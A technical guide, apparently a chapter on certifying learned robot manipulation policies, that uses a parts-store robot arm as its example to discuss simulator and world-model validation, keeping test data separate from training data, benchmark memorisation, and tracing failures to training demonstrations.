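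Video models avoid the work of modelling every object. For *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA generated about 300,000 trajectories totalling 827 hours, or roughly ten seconds each. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, describe a process with four steps:

1. Fine-tune a video model on recordings of the robot.
2. Give it a starting image and an instruction, and let it generate a video of the robot doing the task.
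3. Use another network to estimate which movements would take the robot from one frame to a later one.
4. Train the policy on the videos and the estimated movements.

The researchers tested this on three real robots with 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task. Adding generated demonstrations raised average success from 37% to 46.4% on a humanoid, from 23% to 37% on a Franka arm, and from 21% to 45.5% on a low-cost arm. In another experiment, the humanoid's real demonstrations showed only picking up and placing objects. Training on generated videos of 14 new behaviours, such as using a vacuum cleaner, raised its average score on those behaviours from 11.2% to 43.2%. In unfamiliar surroundings, the average rose from zero to 28.5%. Some tasks allowed partial credit, so these scores aren't all completion rates.

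For an assessor, the third step is the weak point. The robot records the operator's commands in an ordinary demonstration, but the commands in a generated one are estimates, so a realistic video can come with the wrong movements. The company could run the estimator on real recordings it wasn't trained on and compare its estimates with the true commands. It could also replay some generated trajectories on the arm in an empty aisle.

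Generated videos also contain no joint readings, so Jang and colleagues entered zeros. The company therefore couldn't count these demonstrations towards the arm-posture row of its ODD, however many postures the videos show.

### Does simulated success predict real success?

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) made physics simulators a credible way to test policies trained on real data. It introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for two common robots. Over about 1,500 runs, performance in simulation correlated strongly with real-world performance.

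Much of the newer work replaces the physics simulator with a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted its Veo video model and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The model ranked the versions well, but its predicted success rates were too low. It sometimes made objects appear from nowhere and had trouble with contact involving small objects. It was also tested only on eight-second runs, while moving a box takes 40 seconds.

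Other world models make policies look better than they are. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this for both models it compared, although it had only five real runs for each task and policy. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps. The company can't apply a standard safety factor because the error can go in either direction.

Several recent studies report very high correlations, where 1 means that the results lie exactly on a rising straight line. The figures come from different kinds of test:

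| Study | Correlation | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| *ProWorld* | 0.95 | Predicted and real success for 12 pairs of policy and task |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 0.983 | Predicted and real success for six policies, each over the same 90 sessions |
| *Physical Canvas* | 0.885 | Predicted and real success for three policies, averaged over four tasks |
| *RoboScape* | 0.953 | A world model and a physics simulator, for saved versions of one policy |

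*RoboScape* (2025) used a simulator as its reference, so its result is not direct evidence about a real robot. Under EASA's guidance on surrogates, such a comparison would count as verification, because it checks one model against another. Validation requires a comparison with empirical data. *DreamTrue* reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, also measured against a simulator. If that simulator were wrong by 6 points on average, the average error relative to reality could be as high as about 13 points.

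In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the world model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged success from the generated video. This tests whether the world model can predict the outcome of given actions, but not whether the policy would choose the same actions after seeing the generated images. The company needs to know this for scenes where a person steps into view.

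*Physical Canvas* (2026) improved its average correlation from a baseline of 0.602 by adding state supervision to a model of vision and touch, but the gain varied widely between tasks. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on two real tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes. The model that best reproduced the types and stages of failure varied with the task and the measure. A model that works well on one task therefore needs to be checked again before it is used for another.

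### What a high correlation leaves out

A correlation can be high even when the predicted success rates are wrong. For *ProWorld* (2026), the line relating the predicted success rate *y* to the real rate *x*, both in percent, is

$$y = 0.82x + 10.53$$

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time in reality would appear to succeed about 19% of the time in the world model. The apparent rate was 26% before the developers added recordings of failures to the training data. The company should therefore keep recordings of its operators' failed attempts, because a world model trained mostly on successes may not learn to predict failures.

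The range of conditions also affects the correlation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran the same π0 policy on a real arm and in a physics simulator. The correlation between matched runs was 0.59 across four starting positions, but about −0.05 without the hardest one. The simulator's results separated the hardest position from the others but didn't help predict differences among the others. If the company tests both empty and crowded aisles, its simulator may show a high correlation only because crowded aisles are harder both in simulation and in reality.

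A simulator can miss rare contact failures without affecting the correlation between simulated and real success rates. Suppose five policies have real success rates between 50% and 90%, and each drops a box in one move out of 500 because the film wrapping slips. If the simulator can't reproduce slipping film, every simulated success rate is 0.2 percentage points too high. Shifting all the rates by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. Yet at 500 moves a day, the arm would drop a box about once a day, which could injure someone.

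*GigaWorld-1* (2026) notes that a test environment should preserve a policy's risk profile as well as its ranking and success rate. It still uses the correlation between rankings as a key measure. That is reasonable for a developer choosing between policies, but the parts-store company has one policy and needs to know how often that policy will hurt someone.

### A procedure for earning credit

The company can ask for credit from its simulator if it does the following:

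1. List the physical effects that matter to the claim, such as friction, shifting loads, braking, camera noise and the delay between an image and a movement. State which of them the simulator includes.
2. Define the tested range in terms of the ODD, and exclude conditions that depend on missing effects.
3. Set the largest acceptable gap between simulation and reality before seeing any results.
4. Draw test cases at random from the range, and run the same frozen policy on each case in the store and in the simulator. Don't use these cases to tune the simulator.
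5. Compare the results run by run, including measurements such as the distance to the nearest person.
6. Claim credit only for the tested range, policy and type of failure, and repeat the comparison when any of them changes.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) matched 906 runs by task, instruction and objects, but compared a policy trained on real data with a separate one trained in simulation, so any difference in results could come from the training as well as from the simulator. Badithela and colleagues used the same policy and random seed for real and simulated runs. For each real run, they averaged simulated runs from 20 slightly different starting positions, because nobody can place a real object perfectly.

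### An example with 50 matched runs

Suppose the company wants credit for moving plain and printed boxes of up to 10 kilograms on the three lower shelves in full lighting. It excludes film-wrapped boxes because its simulator treats every surface as rigid. A dummy stands in for a person in each run.

The company sets three limits in advance. The simulated and real success rates must differ by less than 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The real arm may come at most 15 centimetres closer to the dummy than the simulated arm does. The real arm must also never break the half-metre rule in a run where the simulated arm keeps it.

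The 50 runs produce these results:

| | Success in simulation | Failure in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the store | 42 | 1 |
| Failure in the store | 2 | 5 |

The real success rate is 86% and the simulated rate is 88%, so the simulator is 2 points too optimistic. The company then makes 5,000 more simulated runs, drawn from the same range, which would take about 56 hours on the real arm. Badithela and colleagues combine the two kinds of run with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate of real success is

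$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if real run *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $f_i$ is the result of the matching simulated run. The last term is the success rate in the *N* extra simulated runs. If that rate is 89%, the estimate is 89 − 2 = 87%.

The 95% margin of error is about 6.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the 50 real runs alone. The company would have needed about 101 real runs to get the same precision without a simulator. These margins use a normal approximation, which is rough with only three disagreements. Badithela and colleagues used a stricter method that is valid for small samples. With 60 matched cases, they needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials when the correlation between matched runs was 0.59 or 0.72, but no fewer when it was close to zero.

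A poor simulator can make the estimate worse. If the simulated and real results had differed in seven runs, five of which succeeded only in simulation, the margin would have been about 10.2 points. More simulated runs wouldn't help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 comparisons.

Suppose the real arm came at most 12 centimetres closer to the dummy than the simulated arm did. The company could then be 95% confident that the difference will be no more than 12 centimetres in at least 94% of further runs within the tested range. It could therefore require 62 centimetres of clearance in simulation, but it would not know how large the error could be in any remaining runs.

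Suppose also that the arm kept to the half-metre rule in every run, so the simulator meets all three limits. The company still can't claim a breach rate of one in 100,000. With no real-only breaches in 50 runs, the simulator could be missing real breaches in up to 5.8% of runs at 95% confidence. A million clean simulated encounters wouldn't reduce that figure, because only matched runs show how often the simulator misses a breach. Supporting the claim this way would take about 300,000 matched runs, which is as many real runs as the company would need without a simulator.

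Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving their absence. The Gemini Robotics team edited hazards into images of real scenes and looked for dangerous behaviour in videos generated from them. In one, after the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the gripper touched a person's hand. The team reproduced the behaviour on a real robot with props. Once a real test has confirmed a failure, the simulator's accuracy no longer matters. The company could search thousands of simulated encounters this way and repeat the worst ones with dummies.

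### When the same model supplies the training and the test

A generative model can create the training demonstrations for a policy and later serve as its test environment. The evaluation can then be circular, because the policy may learn the model's mistakes and score well by repeating them.

Another team found a one-second delay between commands and movements in AgiBot World Beta. A video model fine-tuned on such recordings would learn that the arm moves a second after each command. Jang and colleagues normally train their movement estimator on the same data as their video model, so the estimator would learn the same delay. A policy trained on the resulting demonstrations would send its commands a second early and succeed in the generated test. On a real arm that responds at once, the policy could close the gripper before reaching the box.

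More generated tests wouldn't expose the error, and neither would a different video model trained on the same recordings. Two models could well share recordings because many developers use the same open datasets. A physics simulator built from measured delays, masses and friction would be a better check because errors in the recordings wouldn't affect it.

Real trials are the most direct way to check generated results independently. In the Veo study, the ordinary test scenes resembled the data used to train both the policies and the video model, but the team compared the model's predictions with trials on real robots. Even a few such trials can expose a common error. If film-wrapped boxes slip in 10% of real grasps but never in generated ones, 30 real grasps have a 96% chance of including at least one slip.

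## Keeping test data independent of training data

Real-world tests can be circular too. If the parts-store company tests its arm in the aisles where it recorded the demonstrations, with the same boxes and colleagues walking past, the policy can do well by repeating what the operators did there.

For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to have "no common data point" with the training and validation sets (DM-06 and DM-07). EASA applies this rule most strictly to the most critical components and may accept some shared data for less critical ones. A correction made after a test may require a new test set. Converting the finished policy to run on the robot's computer does not, because the test is repeated only to check whether the conversion changed anything.

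### Obeying the rule without achieving its purpose

Whether the test data is independent of the training data depends on what counts as a data point. Suppose the company counts each camera frame as one and holds out a random fifth of its 3.6 million frames for testing. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also held out is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have a nearly identical training frame a thirtieth of a second away.

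Putting each whole demonstration in either the training set or the test set prevents this. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) divides 442 demonstrations this way, using 398 for training and 44 for evaluation. But test demonstrations can still closely resemble training demonstrations. If the company recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 60 scenes and held out 600 at random, each test demonstration would have about 40 training demonstrations from the same scene.

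The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends withholding from training whatever a claim is about. A company that claims its robot can handle new boxes has to reserve some boxes for testing and keep them out of training. It can use the same gripper camera in training and testing, because the robot will also use that camera at work.

### What test data means for a robot that acts

The test data for a robot policy are the conditions of physical runs, rather than a file of labelled pictures as for an image classifier. A file of held-out demonstrations is less useful because it shows only whether the policy would choose the operator's next movement in situations that the operator created. For each test case, the company should write down the arm's starting posture, the shelf, the boxes, the instruction and any disturbance, such as a colleague stepping out after eight seconds. It should also decide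 in advance how to judge the recording of the run, which is the outcome of the test.

The Toyota Research Institute followed EASA's rule literally in its simulated tests for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It drew starting conditions from the same distribution as the training data but never reused the exact conditions from training. This is a fair way to measure performance under familiar conditions, and the institute tested deliberately altered conditions separately.

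Software can help check how similar a test task is to the training data. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RADAR, which finds the training demonstrations most similar to a test task and uses a vision-language model to compare them with it. The model classifies the task as already covered, different in appearance but needing the same movements, or needing new movements. With the best model, the classification was correct 92.5% of the time for picking and placing objects, but no more than 64.3% of the time for folding a dress.

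RADAR also ran on more than a million demonstrations. It flagged a visual difference in some test scenes that people had classified as familiar, because there was a person in the background. That difference would matter to the parts-store company, but RADAR compares only the first image and the instruction, so it would miss the colleague who steps out after eight seconds.

### Benchmarks that reward memorisation

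LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which many VLAs score above 95%, has little separation between training and test data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and only slightly.

In tests that changed the objects, positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings, success rates for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 fell from over 90% to as low as zero. Results were worst when objects were moved or the task changed. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two never did. Policies also reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, and carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters.

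*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates, in percent, for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 |
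| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Image noise | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 77.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT's fairly good result with reworded instructions is misleading, because on one group of tasks it did almost as well with no instruction at all. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the policy usually went for the original one, and success dropped almost to zero. The company should include pairs of test cases with identical shelves but instructions that call for different actions, because a policy that ignores the instruction can't pass both.

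A later experiment shows how far memory alone can go. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, replaced the trained policy with a lookup in the LIBERO demonstrations. At each moment, the program finds the stored frames most similar to the current situation and averages the movements that followed them:

$$\pi(q) = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-d(q,i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d(q,j)/\tau}}$$

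Here *q* is the current situation, $a_i$ is the sequence of movements that followed stored frame *i*, and *d* is the distance between the current situation and the one in the stored frame. The number τ sets how quickly a frame's weight $\alpha_i$ falls with distance.

This lookup succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO trials and 82.4% of trials on 420 LIBERO-Plus variants, where it beat seven of nine VLAs. π0.5 did better on the variants, at 85.5%, while π0-FAST fell from 90.6% on LIBERO to 25.7% on the variants. Even the altered tasks can therefore be solved largely by reusing demonstrations, so a good score on them is only modest evidence of generalisation.

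The best models no longer typically show the large drops of 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one current model, without extra training, scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, which is still a gap of almost 17 points. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, measures such changes against each policy's own score on unaltered tasks, so that a high starting score doesn't hide a large loss.

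As a control, the company could build a lookup from its 3,000 demonstrations and run it on the same test cases as the VLA, in a closed-off aisle with dummies. If the lookup did nearly as well as the VLA, the test cases would be too close to the training data to support a claim about new conditions.

### Independent evaluation on real robots

Several groups have tried to make real-world tests harder to influence. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks, then ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. The ranking from 612 such comparisons was closer to that of an exhaustive evaluation than the ranking from a conventional fixed set of tasks. Although the scenes were new, every test used the DROID robot, and the policies had trained on DROID's recordings. An assessor also can't learn from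 a ranking how often the best policy fails.

RoboArena lets developers run their policies on their own servers without handing over the model. The robot has to send its camera images to those servers, so a developer could keep them. If the parts-store company tests a supplier's model this way, it should assume that the supplier has seen the test cases.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent evaluation, with 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites in September and October 2026. Evaluators made up tasks on the spot, and no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. In a separate part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned policies on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. After this fine-tuning, π0.5 averaged 84% on one type of arm and 93.6% on another.

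The large difference between these results doesn't isolate the effect of a new site, because the policies in the first part had no demonstrations of the tasks, and many of the tasks were harder. The comparison does show why a success rate should be reported with the source of the demonstrations.

The Toyota study controlled each trial more carefully. In 1,800 real-world trials, the evaluators didn't know which policy they were running. They ran every policy in random order from one starting condition before moving to the next, and arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the camera image. Other staff rechecked about 27% of a larger set of trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them.

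Blinding prevents an evaluator from favouring a policy, but it doesn't ensure that the test tasks are new. The institute found it hard to devise real tasks that were clearly distinct from several years of its own recordings. An outside evaluator can do this more easily. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports tests of its robot policies by three other institutions. The parts-store company could ask another firm with a similar store to do the same.

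### A procedure for the parts store

The company can keep its test data reasonably independent if it does the following:

1. Before recording any demonstrations, reserve some aisles, boxes and people for testing.
2. Freeze the base model and create the test cases after its training cut-off date.
3. Include newly made objects, such as cartons with freshly printed designs.
4. Give the test cases to a separate team, which tells the developers only whether the policy passed each requirement.
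5. Log every use, with the date, the policy's content hash, the cases and who saw the results.
6. Retire test cases according to a rule written in advance.

Choosing what to reserve for testing after the data has been collected wastes some of it. Suppose the company wants to split its existing 3,000 demonstrations by aisle, box type and operator, with a fifth of each reserved for testing. If the three are unrelated, only 0.2³ of the demonstrations, or 24, combine a reserved aisle, box type and operator and can be used for testing. Another 1,536 involve nothing reserved and can be used for training. The remaining 1,440 mix reserved and unreserved elements, so the company can't use them for either purpose.

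Nobody steers the arm in a physical test, so the separation of people between training and test data concerns those who walk past and those who arrange the shelves. An operator who always left boxes flush with the shelf edge while recording will probably do the same when setting up a test.

The cut-off date rules out only exact copies. *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating robot world models, uses newly generated, unpublished clips to avoid such copies, but its scenes and instructions come from public data sets that a model may have seen. Similarly, a new carton can resemble thousands of old ones. Newly made objects shouldn't replace ordinary stock in the test set, which has to represent the store. The company should report results for new objects and ordinary stock separately.

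Finally, the company has to keep test recordings out of the training data. If it retrains on logs from the robot, an automatic script could collect the test runs along with everything else. Giving each test run a permanent identifier lets the script exclude it.

### A random split and a split by aisle

Suppose the store has ten aisles, with 300 demonstrations from each. The company trains policy A on 2,400 demonstrations chosen at random and tests it under the starting conditions of the other 600. It trains policy B on the 2,400 demonstrations from eight aisles and tests it 600 times in the remaining two. Policy A succeeds 94% of the time and policy B 81%.

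| Test | Shared with the training data | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, random split | Aisles, boxes, people, building | The robot succeeds in about 94% of moves in these ten aisles, as they were during recording. |
| Policy B, split by aisle | Boxes, people, building | The robot succeeds in about 81% of moves in an aisle of this store where nobody recorded demonstrations. |

If the robot will only ever work in these ten aisles and they hardly change, the random split, which gave the higher figure, is closer to its job. If staff regularly rearrange the racks, the company should rely on the 81%. Neither result supports a claim about a second store, because that would need test runs there.

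The 81% is also less certain than it would be with 600 independent runs, because the runs took place in only two aisles. If results within an aisle have a correlation of just 0.05, the earlier formula for grouped data gives 600/(1 + 299 × 0.05), or the equivalent of about 38 independent runs. The margin of error is then roughly 12.5 percentage points instead of 3. Reserving more aisles would reduce it much more than making more runs in the same two.

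If the company retrains on all ten aisles after testing B, the result is a third policy that neither test measured. The company can install B itself, or it can test the third policy separately before installing it and cite B's result only as evidence about the training method.

### When to retire a test set

Developers learn something about the test cases from every result they see. Suppose they learn only whether each policy passed, and use that to choose the next one. The first test then has one possible policy, the second has two and the third has four. After *k* tests, a statistical guarantee has to cover 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 possible policies.

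For one policy, the 18,400 independent trials calculated earlier leave a 5% risk that the measured failure rate is off by 0.01 or more. If the company reuses the same trials, the risk that at least one of the measured rates is off by that much is bounded by

$$P \le 0.05\,(2^k - 1)$$

The bound is 15% after two uses, 35% after three and 75% after four. At the fifth use it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and developers who aren't trying to beat the test will usually exhaust it more slowly. But detailed scores or videos would reveal much more than a pass or a fail.

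The company has to repeat the physical tests for every new policy anyway, so it can draw new starting positions and combinations of boxes each time with little extra work. Reserved aisles and newly made cartons are harder to replace, so the retirement rule should protect those.

A reasonable rule would retire a case after three uses, or sooner if the developers change the data or training because of its result, if anyone who trains the policy sees its details, or if its recording reaches a supplier. Retired cases can move to the validation set, where the developers may study them freely. The rule should also apply when developers correct an honest mistake. The Toyota team discovered an error in how it had scaled its pretraining data only after finishing its evaluations. A robot maker that fixed such an error and retrained would have a new policy, and should test it on cases that hadn't influenced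 the fix.

### When the pretraining data are secret

If the supplier keeps its pretraining data secret, the company can't show that the test conditions were new to the policy. It can't run a search like RADAR's, and a summary of the web data wouldn't list individual pictures. The pretraining data might include a similar store or the same brand of shelving. It might even include this store, if the supplier collects recordings from its customers' robots, and the company should ask about that in the contract.

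The failure rate measured on fresh, representative cases is still valid even if the robot is familiar with the scenes, because that familiarity will also help it in deployment.

The company cannot make the wider claim that the policy can handle unfamiliar things. It could truthfully write, "These test cases did not exist when the base model was frozen, and none of the reserved aisles, boxes or people appear in our own demonstrations." If the arm then moved 20 newly printed cartons without trouble, the company could report success with those 20, but it could not know whether next year's packaging will be as close to something in the pretraining data as those cartons were.

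## Tracing a robot's failure to particular demonstrations

A policy that passed all its tests can still fail at work. Suppose that after three months of work, the parts-store arm swings a box past a colleague's gloved hand, 20 centimetres away. The company wants to know whether some of its 3,000 demonstrations taught the arm to do this, so that it can correct them. An assessor would want to know too, since the safety case includes the claim that the operators kept half a metre away in every staged recording of a hand in a shelf.

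### What the robot has to record

EASA says that engineers, certification authorities, safety investigators and others may need more insight into a learned system than learning assurance provides. The applicant identifies these people (EXP-01), works out what each needs explained (EXP-02) and chooses suitable methods (EXP-03). Most of the methods EASA mentions come from image recognition, such as the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected an output. A saliency map might show that the glove had little effect on the policy's output, but the company couldn't use it to find which recordings to fix.

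Under EXP-09, the applicant provides the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. Recording starts automatically, no later than the system starts. After an accident, an investigator should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs from the data, and the storage should keep the data for a long time without power. The system should also monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits, and record the results (EXP-05 to EXP-08).

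The arm's log therefore needs the camera images, joint readings, instructions, output movements and the policy's content hash. It should also include the random seed, because many VLAs start from random noise each time they generate a chunk of movements, and an engineer who replays the same images without the seed may get a different movement. Written notes are a poor substitute for this log. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, checked an operator's score sheet against the robot's recordings of 1,340 attempts, and the recordings contradicted the sheet in 27 of them.

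### Three ways to rank demonstrations

Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. EASA doesn't ask applicants to identify the training examples behind an output.

Nearest-neighbour search is the least demanding method. An engineer takes the camera frames from just before the arm went wrong and finds the closest training frames, using the same kind of learned feature space that can measure coverage. The result shows which recordings look like the incident, but not what the policy learned from them. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot had to put a book in the back compartment of a caddy. A search by visual features selected 45 demonstrations as helpful, but 23 of them showed the same scene with the book going into the front compartment.

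Datamodels rely on repeated training instead. The developer trains many policies, each on a different random subset of the demonstrations, and measures how well each one performs. A regression then gives every demonstration $z_i$ a score $\tau_i$, chosen so that the scores in a subset $D'$ add up to roughly the measured performance:

$$\hat{f}(D') = \sum_{z_i \in D'} \tau_i$$

Policies tended to do worse when their training set included a demonstration with a negative score. Estimating 3,000 scores with an ordinary regression requires at least 3,000 trained policies. If the demonstrations came from 60 scenes, the company could score whole scenes instead and reduce the minimum to 60, but noisy measurements would require more policies.

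Influence functions estimate the effect of a demonstration from a single trained policy, without retraining. The influence of a training example *z* on some quantity *f*, measured on a test case $\hat{z}$, is

$$\Psi(\hat{z}, z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat{z};\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

The rightmost gradient describes how the error ℓ on the training example changes with the network's parameters θ. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the parameters would move if the example counted for more. The leftmost gradient converts that movement into a change in *f*. With *n* training examples, removing *z* changes *f* by about −Ψ/*n*.

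For example, suppose a model with one parameter learns the average distance that operators kept from a hand, using half the squared difference as its error. The average over 100 demonstrations is 60 centimetres, but in one of them the operator kept a distance of only 10 centimetres. The gradient of the error on that demonstration is 60 − 10 = 50, and *H* and the gradient of *f* are both 1, so the influence is −50. The formula predicts that removing the demonstration would raise the average by 0.5 centimetres, close to the true increase of 0.505 centimetres.

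The prediction is this close because the model has a single best parameter value and training finds it. A deep network has no single best value, and for a VLA, *H* would have billions of rows, so practical methods approximate *H*.

### From one prediction to a whole run

For an image classifier, *f* is usually the error on one picture. A robot's failure results from hundreds of decisions, and nobody has a list of the correct movements for a run that the robot carried out by itself. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, get around this by using only the outcome of each run. They calculate the influence of a demonstration ξ as

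$$\Psi_\pi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here τ is a run of *T* steps, and *R* is 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed. Ψ<sub>a</sub> is an ordinary influence function that estimates how much the demonstrator's action *a* in situation *s* raised the probability that the robot would choose action *a*′ in situation *s*′. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions taken in successful runs more likely, and a low score if it made those taken in failed runs more likely. The parts-store company would set *R* to −1 whenever the arm broke the half-metre rule, even if it delivered the box.

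*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) avoids physical runs by replacing the success rate with the policy's error on held-out demonstrations. In a test on one simulated task, this reduced performance only slightly. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses held-out demonstrations, but scores each recorded moment by its largest influence on any one held-out moment, because averaging over all held-out moments adds noise.

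Held-out demonstrations can't reveal a failure that never occurs in them. In another experiment, Cowling found that a VLA's error on held-out demonstrations was correlated with its success rate once the arm had started moving (rank correlation −0.81), but much less with how often the arm started (−0.18). A ranking based on this error could therefore easily miss recordings from which the policy learned to keep the arm still. For the near miss, the company should base the ranking on actual runs with a dummy hand.

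### Does removing the flagged demonstrations help?

Most experiments test these methods by removing low-ranked demonstrations, or adding high-ranked ones, and checking whether the retrained policy improves. Agia and colleagues did this on three simulated tasks and three real ones. Two of the real tasks resemble an incident investigation.

In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding the bin, and the rest showed lifting it. The researchers changed the bin's weight distribution, which the cameras couldn't show, and the policy failed every time because it always slid the bin. They then used 25 runs of the failing policy to select demonstrations, and the retrained policies succeeded in 84 to 88% of attempts. A method that ranks demonstrations by general quality favoured the sliding ones because they were more uniform.

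In the other task, the robot pulled a book from a shelf, and had to pull it differently if another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls had appeared more often with a white background in training, so the policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. CUPID identified the demonstrations behind this shortcut, and success rose to 84%. A competing method, which compares what failed and successful runs look like, apparently attributed the failures to the stacked book. An investigator watching the videos could easily make the same mistake.

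Dass and colleagues developed a method for selecting useful data from larger collections. Across 50 simulated tasks, it did 10% better than the best method based on similarity. It also had the highest success in four real-robot settings with data from Open X-Embodiment, including one with a robot that doesn't appear in that data. The highest- and lowest-ranked recordings often looked alike, because the same scene can be paired with a helpful or a harmful action.

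CUPID's main experiments used small policies. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied influence functions to π0, which has billions of parameters, with 2,500 simulated demonstrations of 50 tasks. Compressing the gradients and approximating *H* cut the computation from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 25.7. On six real tasks, a policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. Removing a third of them at random reduced this to 50%, while removing the third that ATHENA ranked lowest raised it to 68%. With 150 runs per policy, chance could explain the difference between 60% and 68%, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between 50% and 68%.

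*RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares each recorded moment with similar moments from a small set of trusted demonstrations, and checks whether both would change the policy, in this case π0.5, in the same direction. Removing the recordings it flagged raised average success on four real tasks from 35% to 67.5%. The method was also much better than DataMIL and *Quality over Quantity* at finding recordings with a timing error, a common defect in pooled data. The company would first have to check the trusted set by hand.

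Independent comparisons are less encouraging. Jeong and colleagues reran several methods on LIBERO, using each to choose one set of demonstrations for ten tasks. Policies trained on DataMIL's selection succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 30.9% for a random selection. RoboDrop reached 33.4%, and the researchers' own method, PICKER, reached 35.3%.

They also used a different random seed to rerun the three methods that require training. Only 40 to 55% of the demonstrations selected in either run were selected in both. A company that ran such a method once and dismissed the operator who recorded the top-ranked demonstration might have dismissed someone else with another seed.

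### A procedure for an incident

The company could investigate the near miss as follows:

1. Save the log and the frozen policy, then reproduce the failure in a closed-off aisle with a dummy hand. Suppose the arm breaks the half-metre rule in 20 of 100 runs.
2. Rank the demonstrations using those runs. Apply the method to the policy that was actually in use, since a newly trained copy may fail for other reasons. Repeat the ranking with other seeds and at least one other method, and keep the demonstrations that reappear near the top.
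3. Give a reviewer 50 flagged demonstrations mixed with 50 random ones, without revealing which are which. Anybody told that a recording is suspect will probably find something wrong with it.
4. Correct what can be corrected, such as a wrong instruction or a timing error, and remove the rest.
5. Retrain several times on the corrected data and equally often on the original data, which serves as the untouched control. If demonstrations were removed, also train policies with the same number removed at random.
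6. Test all the policies on fresh runs with new gloves, boxes and hand positions, in mixed order, with an operator who doesn't know which policy is running.

The random removals in the fifth step matter because discarding data can itself change the result. On one of CUPID's simulated tasks, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

When editing the demonstrations seems to fix a failure, a control policy trained on the original demonstrations helps check for other causes. Cowling fixed arms that never started moving by removing the idle moments from the demonstrations. The tests before and after the removal took place on different days, so the robot could have changed in between. To check, Cowling retrained a policy on the original demonstrations and tested it alongside the policies trained on the edited ones. The retrained policy failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts, so a change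 in the robot is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Even so, the idle moments alone weren't enough to cause the failure. Two other policies of the same kind, trained on the original demonstrations, started in 12 of 20 attempts. Policies of two other kinds, trained on the same demonstrations, started in all 610 attempts. The company might therefore be able to fix a failure by changing the training method without changing the data.

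### How many times to retrain

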